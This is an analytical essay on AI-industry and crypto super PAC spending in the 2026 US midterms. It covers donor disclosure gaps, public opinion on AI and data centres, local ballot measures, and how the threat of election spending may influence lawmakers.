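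Ads funded by AI investors may leave out AI because other topics move more voters, not necessarily to hide who paid. In a Texas Republican primary, talking about Trump is more likely to sway voters than talking about a federal framework for AI. Either way, nothing in the ad would lead viewers to wonder whether an AI investor had paid for it.

Leading the Future does advertise its views on AI policy, but through its nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at the nonprofit's launch that it would run issue ads supporting federal rather than state regulation. Build American AI has also paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, according to a Wired report cited by Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group. Because the nonprofit's donors are unnamed, voters rarely see an ad that both discusses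 AI and shows who funded it.

Committee names also obscure who paid. Federal disclaimers name the group that paid for an ad, so viewers see "Think Big", "American Mission", "Jobs and Democracy" or "Defending Our Values". These names are as uninformative as "USA Forward", which Dowling and colleagues invented for their experiment. A viewer who looks up Think Big in the filings will find that its main donor is Leading the Future, and must then look up that group's donors to find Marc Andreessen or Greg Brockman. Most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy can be traced only as far as Public First Action.

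A top-donor disclaimer might not fix this. If the rule covered only a committee's direct donors, Think Big's ads would name Leading the Future, which nine in ten Americans hadn't heard of in April. The rule would have to require tracing the money through each committee and nonprofit to a person or a company, which is harder because committees also pass money to one another. Koltai found that the bipartisan Public First PAC had paid out $4.4 million, including $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. It had received only $1 million from Public First Action, so most of what it passed on must have come from other donors.

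Even people who read the filings can get the totals wrong, because committees often report a gift from a partnership or limited liability company twice, once under the firm's name and again under its owners' names. Campaign Legal Center's list of Leading the Future's donors totals $125.1 million, including $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Ben Horowitz and $50 million from their firm. If the firm's $50 million is the same money as the two men's gifts, the true total is $75.1 million, which is the figure that Citation Needed, Molly White's publication, gives for the network. Double counting would explain the $125 million in Koltai's article more simply than money held by the nonprofit arm. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the AI industry's giving to super PACs and dark-money groups at more than $180 million, which may include the same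 duplication.

When a committee raises money late, its donors stay hidden until the primary is over, and new committees can appear in races that national reporters seldom cover. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) describes how a new political entity with links to the AI industry bought a burst of ads in the Democratic primary for Delaware's attorney general. State attorneys general enforce state law, so the office matters to companies worried about state regulation.

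### The two Delaware companies

The most disputed form of concealment involves whom Leading the Future pays rather than who funds it. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the network's two party arms, Think Big and American Mission. By the end of April, Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its money, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid about 94 percent, just over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. By late October, according to The Intercept's analysis, these payments had grown to $21.3 million and $17.4 million, a total of $38.7 million.

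Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Both gave a mail centre in Nevada as their address, and neither had a website. Campaign Legal Center found no client for Lantern except Think Big, and none for Summit Ridge except American Mission and a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds. Yet the two companies supposedly supplied almost everything a campaign buys. Think Big's payments to Lantern covered polling, research, television and print ads, mail, texting and several kinds of consulting.

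Federal law requires a committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. It doesn't always have to name the firms its suppliers hire, because the FEC decided in 1983 that Walter Mondale's presidential campaign could report only its main media firm. The FEC reasoned that the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated with it as an independent business, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, so the super PACs must name the pollsters, consultants and ad buyers who did the work.

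The FEC has acted in similar cases. In his 1996 Senate campaign, Louis "Woody" Jenkins paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company had links to the white supremacist David Duke, and he admitted that he wanted to keep its name off the reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through one of its vendors. The evidence against the AI committees is more circumstantial. The complaint shows a striking pattern, but nobody has admitted a motive, and public records don't show whether the two companies have employees of their own.

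Three commissioners read the rule more narrowly in 2022, when they voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee. They did so partly because they thought a committee had to name the final recipient only when the first one merely passed the money on. Campaign Legal Center calls that view legally wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. Even under the narrower reading, Leading the Future's committees would have broken the law if Lantern and Summit Ridge only forwarded payments. If the companies planned the ads and managed the suppliers themselves, the committees would have a much better defence.

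Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, and it didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC can't settle the matter for now because it has too few commissioners to act on complaints. In Sledge's article, Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggests that some suppliers may not want anyone to know they work for the network. Without the names, rivals and reporters also can't check whether a super PAC and a candidate use the same consultant, which is one way to detect illegal coordination.

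A ruling against the committees would reveal consultants and media buyers whom few voters have heard of, but no donors, so its direct effect on votes would probably be negligible. An opponent could still run ads about secret payments through mailbox companies, but the 2016 experiment gives some reason to doubt that such ads would work. Viewers who read that USA Forward hid its donors turned against Erickson at least as readily as other viewers did.

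## When the industry itself becomes the campaign issue

Election spending can hurt the donors behind it even if hardly anyone reads the disclaimers on their ads. If opponents, reporters and rival donors talk about the money enough, the spender becomes a campaign issue, and voters may care more about regulating it. AI did become a campaign issue in 2026, but mainly because of data centres and electricity bills, and there is little evidence that the super PACs' spending made it one.

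### How a donor becomes the story

AI industry spending becomes a campaign issue only if someone with an audience decides to raise it. An opponent can put the donor in an ad, a reporter can investigate the campaign finance filings, and a rival donor can pay for ads. Any of them may give up early. An opponent has limited air time, so an ad about a donor replaces one about prices or health care. Reporters lose interest when the sums stop being surprising. Rival donors invite questions about their own money, as Public First did in New York.

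Publicity then has to raise the salience of the issue. A voter can strongly favour AI regulation and still choose a candidate because of the cost of groceries. The effect on one race is roughly:

change in margin = share of voters who decide on the issue × (share of them who choose one side − share who choose the other)

If 1 percent of voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, and 80 percent of those choose the one who favours stricter rules, the margin moves by 0.6 points. That is about a third of the effect of a 1,000-airing advertising lead in a House race. The 0.6 points is an upper limit, because many of those voters would have chosen the same candidate out of party loyalty.

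Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on AI. In New York's 12th District they could hardly find one, since Alex Bores and Micah Lasher had both sponsored the same AI safety law. Finally, the backlash has to be a response to the spending, rather than to something else about AI, such as higher electricity bills.

### Elon Musk in Wisconsin

The best-known case of a donor becoming the main issue in a campaign is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 1, 2025. Elon Musk, who was then leading Donald Trump's effort to cut federal spending, supported the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million. He offered voters $100 to sign a petition against "activist judges" and gave out two $1 million checks at a rally in Green Bay. All sides together spent about $100 million, a record for an American judicial election.

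Democrats built much of their campaign around Elon Musk. Susan Crawford, the candidate they backed, called her opponent "Elon Schimel" in a debate. She won by about 10 points in a state that Trump had carried five months earlier by less than one point.

Comparisons with other races give mixed evidence for the conclusion of many commentators that Musk cost Schimel the race. In 2023, without Musk, the liberal candidate for the same court won by 11 points, so Schimel did no worse than the conservative before him. But the candidate Republicans favoured for state schools superintendent lost by only about 6 points on the same day as Schimel. Musk could explain that gap, but so could abortion, which mattered far more in the court race. About 2.4 million people voted, up from 1.8 million in 2023, and Musk may have brought out voters on both sides. No published study appears to have separated his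 effect from other factors.

Musk's spending was large enough to matter. Crawford won by about 239,000 votes, so reversing the result would have required around 119,000 people to switch sides. Sides and colleagues estimate that each vote costs $125 to $200 in races for governor and senator. At that rate, $20 million would gain 100,000 to 160,000 votes if the other side didn't respond with its own ads. Crawford's side did respond, on a similar scale, which is enough to explain why Musk's money failed, whether or not there was a backlash.

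The AI donors would be less likely to provoke such a reaction. Almost everyone in Wisconsin knew who Musk was, while only 9 percent of Americans had heard of Leading the Future in April 2026.

### AIPAC's quieter money

A donor can still help defeat candidates after its name becomes a liability, as the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby, did in 2024. Its super PAC, the United Democracy Project, spent about $15 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and more than $8 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri, both Democrats who had criticised Israel. Most of the ads discussed subjects other than Israel. Bowman lost his primary by 17 points and Bush lost hers by about 5. The victories made AIPAC itself an issue in Democratic primaries, and some candidates now promise to refuse its help.

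AIPAC began spending some of its money less visibly that spring and has continued to do so. In Oregon, a group that supports scientists running for office promoted Maxine Dexter in a House primary. After she won, filings showed that the United Democracy Project had given the group at least $1 million. Before the Illinois primaries of March 2026, reporters linked AIPAC to committees such as Elect Chicago Women, whose candidates included Melissa Bean, who won, and Laura Fine, who lost.

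Spending openly had just gone badly for the United Democracy Project in New Jersey. In a special House primary in February 2026, it spent more than $2 million attacking Tom Malinowski, a moderate former congressman, who narrowly lost to Analilia Mejia, a much harsher critic of Israel. The ads may well have caused that result, probably through the mechanism in Bird and Peress's model of crowded primaries, in which votes the target loses go to whichever rival is available. That can happen whether or not voters know or care who paid for the ads.

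In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), managing editor Maia Hibbett said that AIPAC's candidates were still winning more often than not, despite its unpopularity. Hundreds of candidates still took its donations. A win rate doesn't show whether the money helped, but the continued donations show that a donor can become much less popular without candidates abandoning it.

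No study appears to have measured how many votes a candidate loses by being linked to AIPAC. The closest evidence comes from experiments on disclosure, which show that information about donors weakens an attack ad. That is a narrower finding than how voters respond to a whole campaign about the donor.

### Dislike of AI and dislike of data centres

Before the election, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, though the share with a negative view depended on the question. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, 46 percent viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively (Angelo, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, 2026). In a New York Times/Siena poll in May, 35 percent called AI mostly bad, 16 percent mostly good and 45 percent neither (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos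 poll in October, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

The Siena poll's 35 percent and the October poll's 57 percent, five months apart, aren't directly comparable, because the Siena poll let people answer "neither" and nearly half did, while almost everyone in the October poll picked a side. Larger majorities express concern about AI. In an NBC News (2026) survey of more than 7,000 adults, reported in September, 70 percent were more worried than excited. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

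Pollsters have to repeat the same question to see a trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares answers from national samples in February and March with answers from June 16 to July 19. The POLITICO Poll has tracked opposition to a data centre within three miles of respondents' homes, and its latest results are in Politico's *Poll* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks about AI regularly and reported its results in Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, and in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

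| Repeated question | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March | 61%, June–July |
| Oppose a data centre within three miles (Politico) | 28%, January | 50%, October |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March | 39%, June–July |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | About the same | 68%, June–July |
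| View AI favourably / unfavourably (Navigator) | 42% / 51%, September | 46% / 45%, October |

Opposition to data centres rose quickly, while Annenberg's measures of opinion on AI and regulation hardly moved. Navigator's numbers for AI had fallen sharply since December but improved in the month before the vote, though part of that one-month change may be sampling noise.

The Annenberg surveys are a rough test of whether AI money created a demand for regulation. The New York primary, which drew by far the most of that money, ended on June 23, a week into the second survey. If the fight over that money had made people nationwide want more regulation, the second survey should have shown some of that change, but it didn't. However, a national sample of 1,320 people would miss a change among voters in the few districts where the spending was concentrated.

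People also dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, from a March survey, 71 percent opposed a local data centre for AI and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup had never asked about data centres before, so it has no trend. (Its figure is far above Annenberg's 49 percent from about the same time, probably because Annenberg's respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed construction.)

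When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other local nuisances, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. These are largely the objections people have to any big industrial site. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

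Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The two groups differed much less on a local data centre, which 64 percent of non-users and 60 percent of heavy users opposed.

Dislike of AI and dislike of data centres overlap. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a post-election event where Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, had heard focus groups call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would increase surveillance. Explaining that data centres also run GPS and Netflix won few of them over.

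### What the 41 ballot measures settled

On November 3, local voters sided with limiting data centres on 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the elections site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped developers or expressed support for data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had also gone against data centres.

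The result is lopsided, but the places that voted were not typical, because a town is most likely to hold such a vote when it already has a dispute over a project. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four of the rejected measures concerned separate pieces of land in one Ohio town, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. A wider sample of Ohioans felt much the same, though, with 71 percent supporting a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

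Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. That makes the measures better evidence of opinion than any House race, where a candidate's party also affects how people vote. But all 41 measures were about data centres, so they don't show whether voters want AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, or what voters think of super PACs.

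### How many votes AI decided

Residents voting on a data centre measure decide only that question, while voters in a House race weigh it along with every other issue. This is why 40 of 41 measures could go the same way in an election where very few people chose their candidates because of AI.

In *Was this the AI election?*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the last polls before the vote. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their decision, while 22 percent named the economy. In battleground states, AI was still below 1 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent named AI as the most important problem facing the country. After the election, Buchanan reported that AI came last in Cygnal's list of what drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

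More people name AI as a concern when they aren't asked for their single top issue. Boudreau reports that 16 percent named it as a policy priority in September, more than twice the share in December 2025 but far behind the cost of living and jobs. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, though voters who want a crackdown did not necessarily vote on that basis.

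Brad Carson of Public First has argued that small groups matter because politics is "about stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues point to guns and abortion, which rarely rank among most voters' top five issues but still have enough supporters to swing close races. For AI to have the same effect, voters focused on it would need to be mostly on the same side and willing to leave their party. If they made up 1 percent of the electorate and split 80–20, as assumed earlier, they would decide only races with margins of 0.6 points or less.

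Voters weren't sure which party to reward. In a September poll, slightly more of them trusted Republicans than Democrats on AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Navigator found a small Democratic advantage in October, but many people trusted neither party or were unsure. Disliking something also need not stop people from voting for it. In the March NBC poll, 30 percent viewed the Democratic Party positively and 52 percent negatively, slightly worse than AI's ratings, and the party won both houses of Congress eight months later.

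### Candidates who ran against the industry

Campaigns acted as though the issue moved more votes than the polls suggest. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governor's races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited by Semafor and quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts Democratic-aligned spending on ads against data centres at $140 million, nearly twice what the AI super PACs spent on all their federal races.

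The party's House campaign committee encouraged the theme. It can't legally coordinate with super PACs, so it posts suggested messages for them on its public website. Hashim and colleagues report that these messages mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. A typical one attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. One Montana ad went much further, with AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

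Republicans joined in. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Campaigns that test their ads have some idea what works, so their choice to run data centre ads is some evidence that those ads are effective. But it doesn't show that they did better than the ads they replaced. Hewitt and colleagues could rarely predict an ad's effect from its content, and campaigns can easily copy a theme because others are using it.

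The most prominent of these ads also targeted data centres more than the super PACs. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires. Brown won. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews's "Data Center Darline" ads presented Darline Graham as Trump's puppet, who cared more about promoting data centres than lowering living costs. Graham lost, but the ads gave voters a reason to oppose her that didn't depend on her donors.

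Candidates who made AI industry spending a central issue had mixed results. Bores lost in New York, and Doug Fiefia won in Utah. Neither race can show how much the message affected the outcome, since Bores also had heavy outside support and Fiefia was already an elected official.

The highest figures for dislike of the spending come from its opponents. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports more results from the Guardrails Alliance survey, in which a quarter of likely voters said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centre construction. The group's political director said AI super PACs were more toxic than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC. If anywhere near a quarter of voters had been willing to switch parties over AI, far more than 1 percent would have listed it as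 a reason for their vote.

### Time's reading and Transformer's

Journalists disagreed about how much AI influenced the 2026 midterms. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Time, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and fuel Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also credits those victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

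Time is right about the campaigns, because data centres clearly shaped what candidates said and where they put their ad money. Transformer's account fits the evidence on votes better. Newsweek offers the most specific numbers for a larger effect. It scored members of Congress on their AI records, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were AI "boosters". But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who survived were boosters too. If 80 percent of Republicans in close districts had such records, 12 of any 15 losers would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. (Newsweek also says that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters. Two of five is 40 percent.)

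Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which is what you would have expected from their parties alone that year.

AI may still have mattered indirectly. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that it touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy. A voter angry about her electricity bill would tell a pollster "cost of living", and polls on the most important issue would not show that a data centre was part of the reason. This is the best argument for Time's reading, but it is hard to test. It also gives the AI donors only a minor role, since local utility bills would have risen whether or not Leading the Future ran ads.

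### Donors who had second thoughts

The clearest backlash against the spending happened inside OpenAI. Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC told The New York Times in February that it expected the second half in the first quarter. That money had not arrived by the end of June.

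By then the donation had become a problem for OpenAI. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, but some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. In a May interview he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. In June OpenAI said in a post that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had no plans to give more "at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, the rival group.

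This case includes the donor's own explanation, which the arguments about voters do not. Brockman told his staff on Slack that the super PAC had become a distraction for them, and Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed his mind. He may have had other reasons. But the donation had damaged his relations with his staff, and there is no comparable evidence about any candidate's relations with voters.

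Losing the $25 million mattered less to Leading the Future than the amount suggests, because the network ended the campaign with money unspent. The employees' $200,000 was less than 1 percent of the gift that Brockman withheld.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than Brockman. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), published on October 5 by the conservative site Townhall, reports that Altman admitted AI political spending had failed. He probably wasn't judging by Leading the Future's win rate in the primaries, which was very high. He also had reason to be harsh, because OpenAI had spent the summer trying to separate itself from the super PAC. His remark is better evidence that the spending had become an embarrassment than that it had lost votes.

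Donors who cut back on political spending can also resume it. In May 2025, weeks after the Wisconsin defeat, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. By October 2026 he had put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns for the midterms, according to Landymore.

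## How spending can sway lawmakers without moving votes

A donor with money left over can influence lawmakers long before the next campaign starts. If a member of Congress expects a super PAC to spend millions against her, she may vote the way it wants to avoid the attack, so the ads never run. This can happen even if the ads would have changed few votes, as long as she believes she could lose her seat because of them.

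### What a threat is worth

The price of defying the group is roughly:

expected loss = chance that the group targets her × vote share its ads would cost her

She goes along with the group if this loss matters more to her than what she would gain by voting the other way. The gain might be support from her own voters or party, or doing what she thinks is right.

How much a lost point of vote share matters depends on the seat. In a House race, an opposing lead of 1,000 ad airings would lower an incumbent's vote share by about 0.85 points and her margin by 1.7. The table shows the resulting chance of re-election. It uses the same illustrative forecasting error as before (a standard deviation of 6 points) and assumes that she puts the chance of an attack at one in five. The primary is a separate example, in which 60,000 people vote, the group spends $1 million at $500 per vote, and results are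 much harder to predict (a standard deviation of 15 points).

| Her race | Chance of winning, no attack | Chance of winning, attack | Expected loss at a one-in-five risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, tied | 50% | 39% | 2.2 points |
| General election, 15 points ahead | 99.4% | 98.7% | 0.1 points |
| Primary, 20 points ahead | 91% | 81% | 1.9 points |

Suppose a lawmaker would give up one percentage point of her chance of re-election to vote as she believes on an AI bill. If her race is tied, a group's threatened spending against her would lower her chance by more than that, so she votes with the group. If she leads by 15 points, she can ignore the threat unless the group might also pay for a challenger in her primary. Most members of Congress hold seats that their party rarely loses, so the primary is the bigger worry.

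A rival donor can weaken the threat. If Public First answered three of every four ads in the tied race, the attack would lower the lawmaker's chance of winning by about 3 points instead of 11. Her expected loss would fall to 0.6 points, and she would vote as she preferred.

A public defeat weakens the threat by changing what the lawmaker believes. Suppose the group loses a high-profile race, and she concludes that its ads are half as powerful as she thought and that its discouraged donors are half as likely to pay for them. Her expected loss again falls to about 0.6 points, even if the ads work as well as before.

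Lawmakers are also safer when they defy a group together. A group with money for four campaigns can credibly threaten to attack a lone rebel, but if 50 lawmakers defy it, it can attack only four of them. It would presumably choose the most vulnerable, and the others would have little to fear.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that considers both candidates' positions when deciding whether to help one of them. This lets the group win support with money it never spends, which may help explain why companies give so little when laws worth billions are at stake. An earlier draft, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2004), describes close races as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each candidate fears that the group will fund the other, so both support the group's position and neither gets any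 money.

The 2013 version also predicts that special interests will give mainly to candidates who win easily. Leading the Future's general-election spending, mostly in safe seats, fits that prediction, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as raising its win rate or avoiding races where AI money might hurt.

### Ohio in 2024

The standard example is the crypto industry's campaign against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was an outspoken critic of crypto. According to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), Fairshake announced in March 2024 that it would target him. Sludge (2024) found in FEC records that one of Fairshake's affiliates then spent $40.1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, nearly all of it on ads bought between August 13 and September 12. Brown lost by about 206,000 votes, or 3.6 points.

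Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, said of Sherrod Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", according to Common Dreams. Vlasto now co-leads Leading the Future. Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, went further, saying the crypto industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate, according to NOTUS's *Sherrod Brown Eclipsed Jon Husted's Fundraising*.

To have decided the Ohio Senate race, Fairshake's ads must have persuaded about 103,000 people to switch, at roughly $390 each. That is almost twice the estimated price of a vote in a Senate race, so the effect would be plausible if the other side had not advertised in response. But the two sides together spent more than $500 million, a record for a race below the presidency, and Fairshake supplied about 8 percent of that. With so many ads already on the air, each new one probably did much less than usual. Donald Trump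 also won Ohio by 11 points that day, which is enough to explain why a Democrat lost there. Fairshake may have tipped the race, but nobody can show that it did.

Politicians behaved as if crypto spending had moved votes. By May 2026, Axios reported, Sherrod Brown had softened his position, and his campaign said he recognised crypto as "a part of America's economy". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also grew less sceptical. Stand With Crypto, the advocacy group linked to Coinbase, raised its rating of Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat who had voted against two crypto bills in 2024, from an F to an A in eight months. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, has used those ratings to decide whom to support or oppose. Pappas and Brown were both running for the Senate in 2026, so each had a reason to want the industry to stay out of his race.

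Fairshake had $165 million at that point and had not said whether it would oppose either of them. This infuriated Republicans, who had promoted the industry's bills and expected help in return. Some suspected that Fairshake was hedging in case Democrats won. The delay made sense if its money works as a threat, because a group that hasn't chosen its targets still has something to offer both parties.

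### One crypto law and one defeat

The crypto industry's first big win in Congress was the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. CNBC presented the law as a result of Fairshake's 2024 spending. A first attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed 48–49, as Democrats worried about the Trump family's crypto business, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. The Senate passed it 68–30 in June 2025, with 18 Democrats in favour, and Trump signed it in July.

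The industry cared more about the CLARITY Act, which would have set rules for the whole crypto market. It would have split oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, giving the smaller agency most of the control. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents saw this as a way for the industry to escape strict regulation, and that the industry denied it.

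The House passed the CLARITY Act 294–134 in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favour, according to COIN360 (2026). In May 2026 the Senate Banking Committee advanced it 15–9, with two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks, joining every Republican, as Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY Act in 15-9 Vote* reports. On September 15 it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed on the Senate floor, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

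No Democrat voted to advance the bill. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) notes that Jon Ossoff, who was defending a seat in closely divided Georgia, did not vote for it, despite the industry's regular threats to repeat what it had done in Ohio. Gallego and Elissa Slotkin had both won their seats in 2024 with Fairshake's support, and neither voted for it on the floor. Three Republicans opposed it because they feared it would hurt lending by community banks, and a fourth, Thom Tillis, switched to no for procedural reasons.

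Money can't be the main explanation for both votes. The industry had more to spend in September 2026 than in June 2025, yet Democratic support in the Senate fell from 18 votes to none. Several other things had changed or differed:

- CLARITY was a much broader bill, and the banks had their own objections. The law firm Steptoe attributes the months of delay mainly to disputes over crypto deposit rewards and ethics provisions.
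- Trump and his family had been making money from crypto while he was in office. Davis-Diver argues that voters' anger at his corruption outweighed the industry's spending, and the first GENIUS vote suggests that the issue already bothered Democrats in 2025.
- The vote came seven weeks before an election, when a Democrat who sided with Trump on crypto would have had to explain it to her own party's voters.

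Republican votes and Trump's support explain most of the 68 votes for the GENIUS Act. The threat of election spending could have mattered only among the Democrats whose votes took the bill past 60. Some of them had said after the failed vote that they still wanted to pass a stablecoin law. A few may have been thinking of Brown's defeat, but the roll call doesn't show whether they were, and members have little reason to admit it.

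By September, acting as a group also protected Democrats. Fairshake could punish a few of them but not a whole caucus, and only about a third of senators face voters in any one election.

### Ohio in 2026

Within days of the CLARITY vote, Fairshake confirmed that it would spend $30 million against Brown, who was running against the Republican Jon Husted to return to the Senate (Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026)). By October 21 its total for the race had passed $55 million, far more than it spent anywhere else (Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026)). Brown won, although Fairshake's final total was about $64 million, which Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) splits into more than $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown.

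Brown's 2026 win is no better evidence about the effect of ads than his 2024 defeat. He lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, so both results would make sense without Fairshake. At $200 per vote, $64 million in unanswered spending would gain 320,000 votes, so Husted might have lost by more without it. But Fairshake took credit for the 2024 result, so it can't easily blame the national mood for 2026, and lawmakers who believed its claim now have a reason to doubt it. White thinks Fairshake's dominance is much diminished. *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called Brown's return a major setback.

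Lawmakers may also have learned from the campaign that softening their position won't protect them. Brown had softened his and had no vote on the CLARITY Act because he was out of office, yet he still drew the largest attack of the year. A threat works only if people expect the group to leave them alone when they comply. However, Fairshake held off until September, so Brown's softer tone may have delayed the attack by some months.

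Fairshake also failed to protect some of its allies. Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost despite nearly $2 million of crypto support. Fairshake did better in Nebraska, where it spent over $13 million against the independent Dan Osborn, and Senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat and his place on the Banking Committee. By Grigera Naón's figures, crypto groups have about $90 million left of the $260 million they raised, so they can threaten lawmakers again in 2028, though it is unclear how many will be frightened.

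### What money does for access

Researchers have trouble measuring what donors get from lawmakers because donors mostly give to lawmakers who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with a randomised experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 members of the House, all from one party, asking each to meet with about a dozen local people to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the attendees had donated to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them "active political donors", while the rest called them "concerned constituents" and were otherwise identical.

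| Who agreed to meet | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

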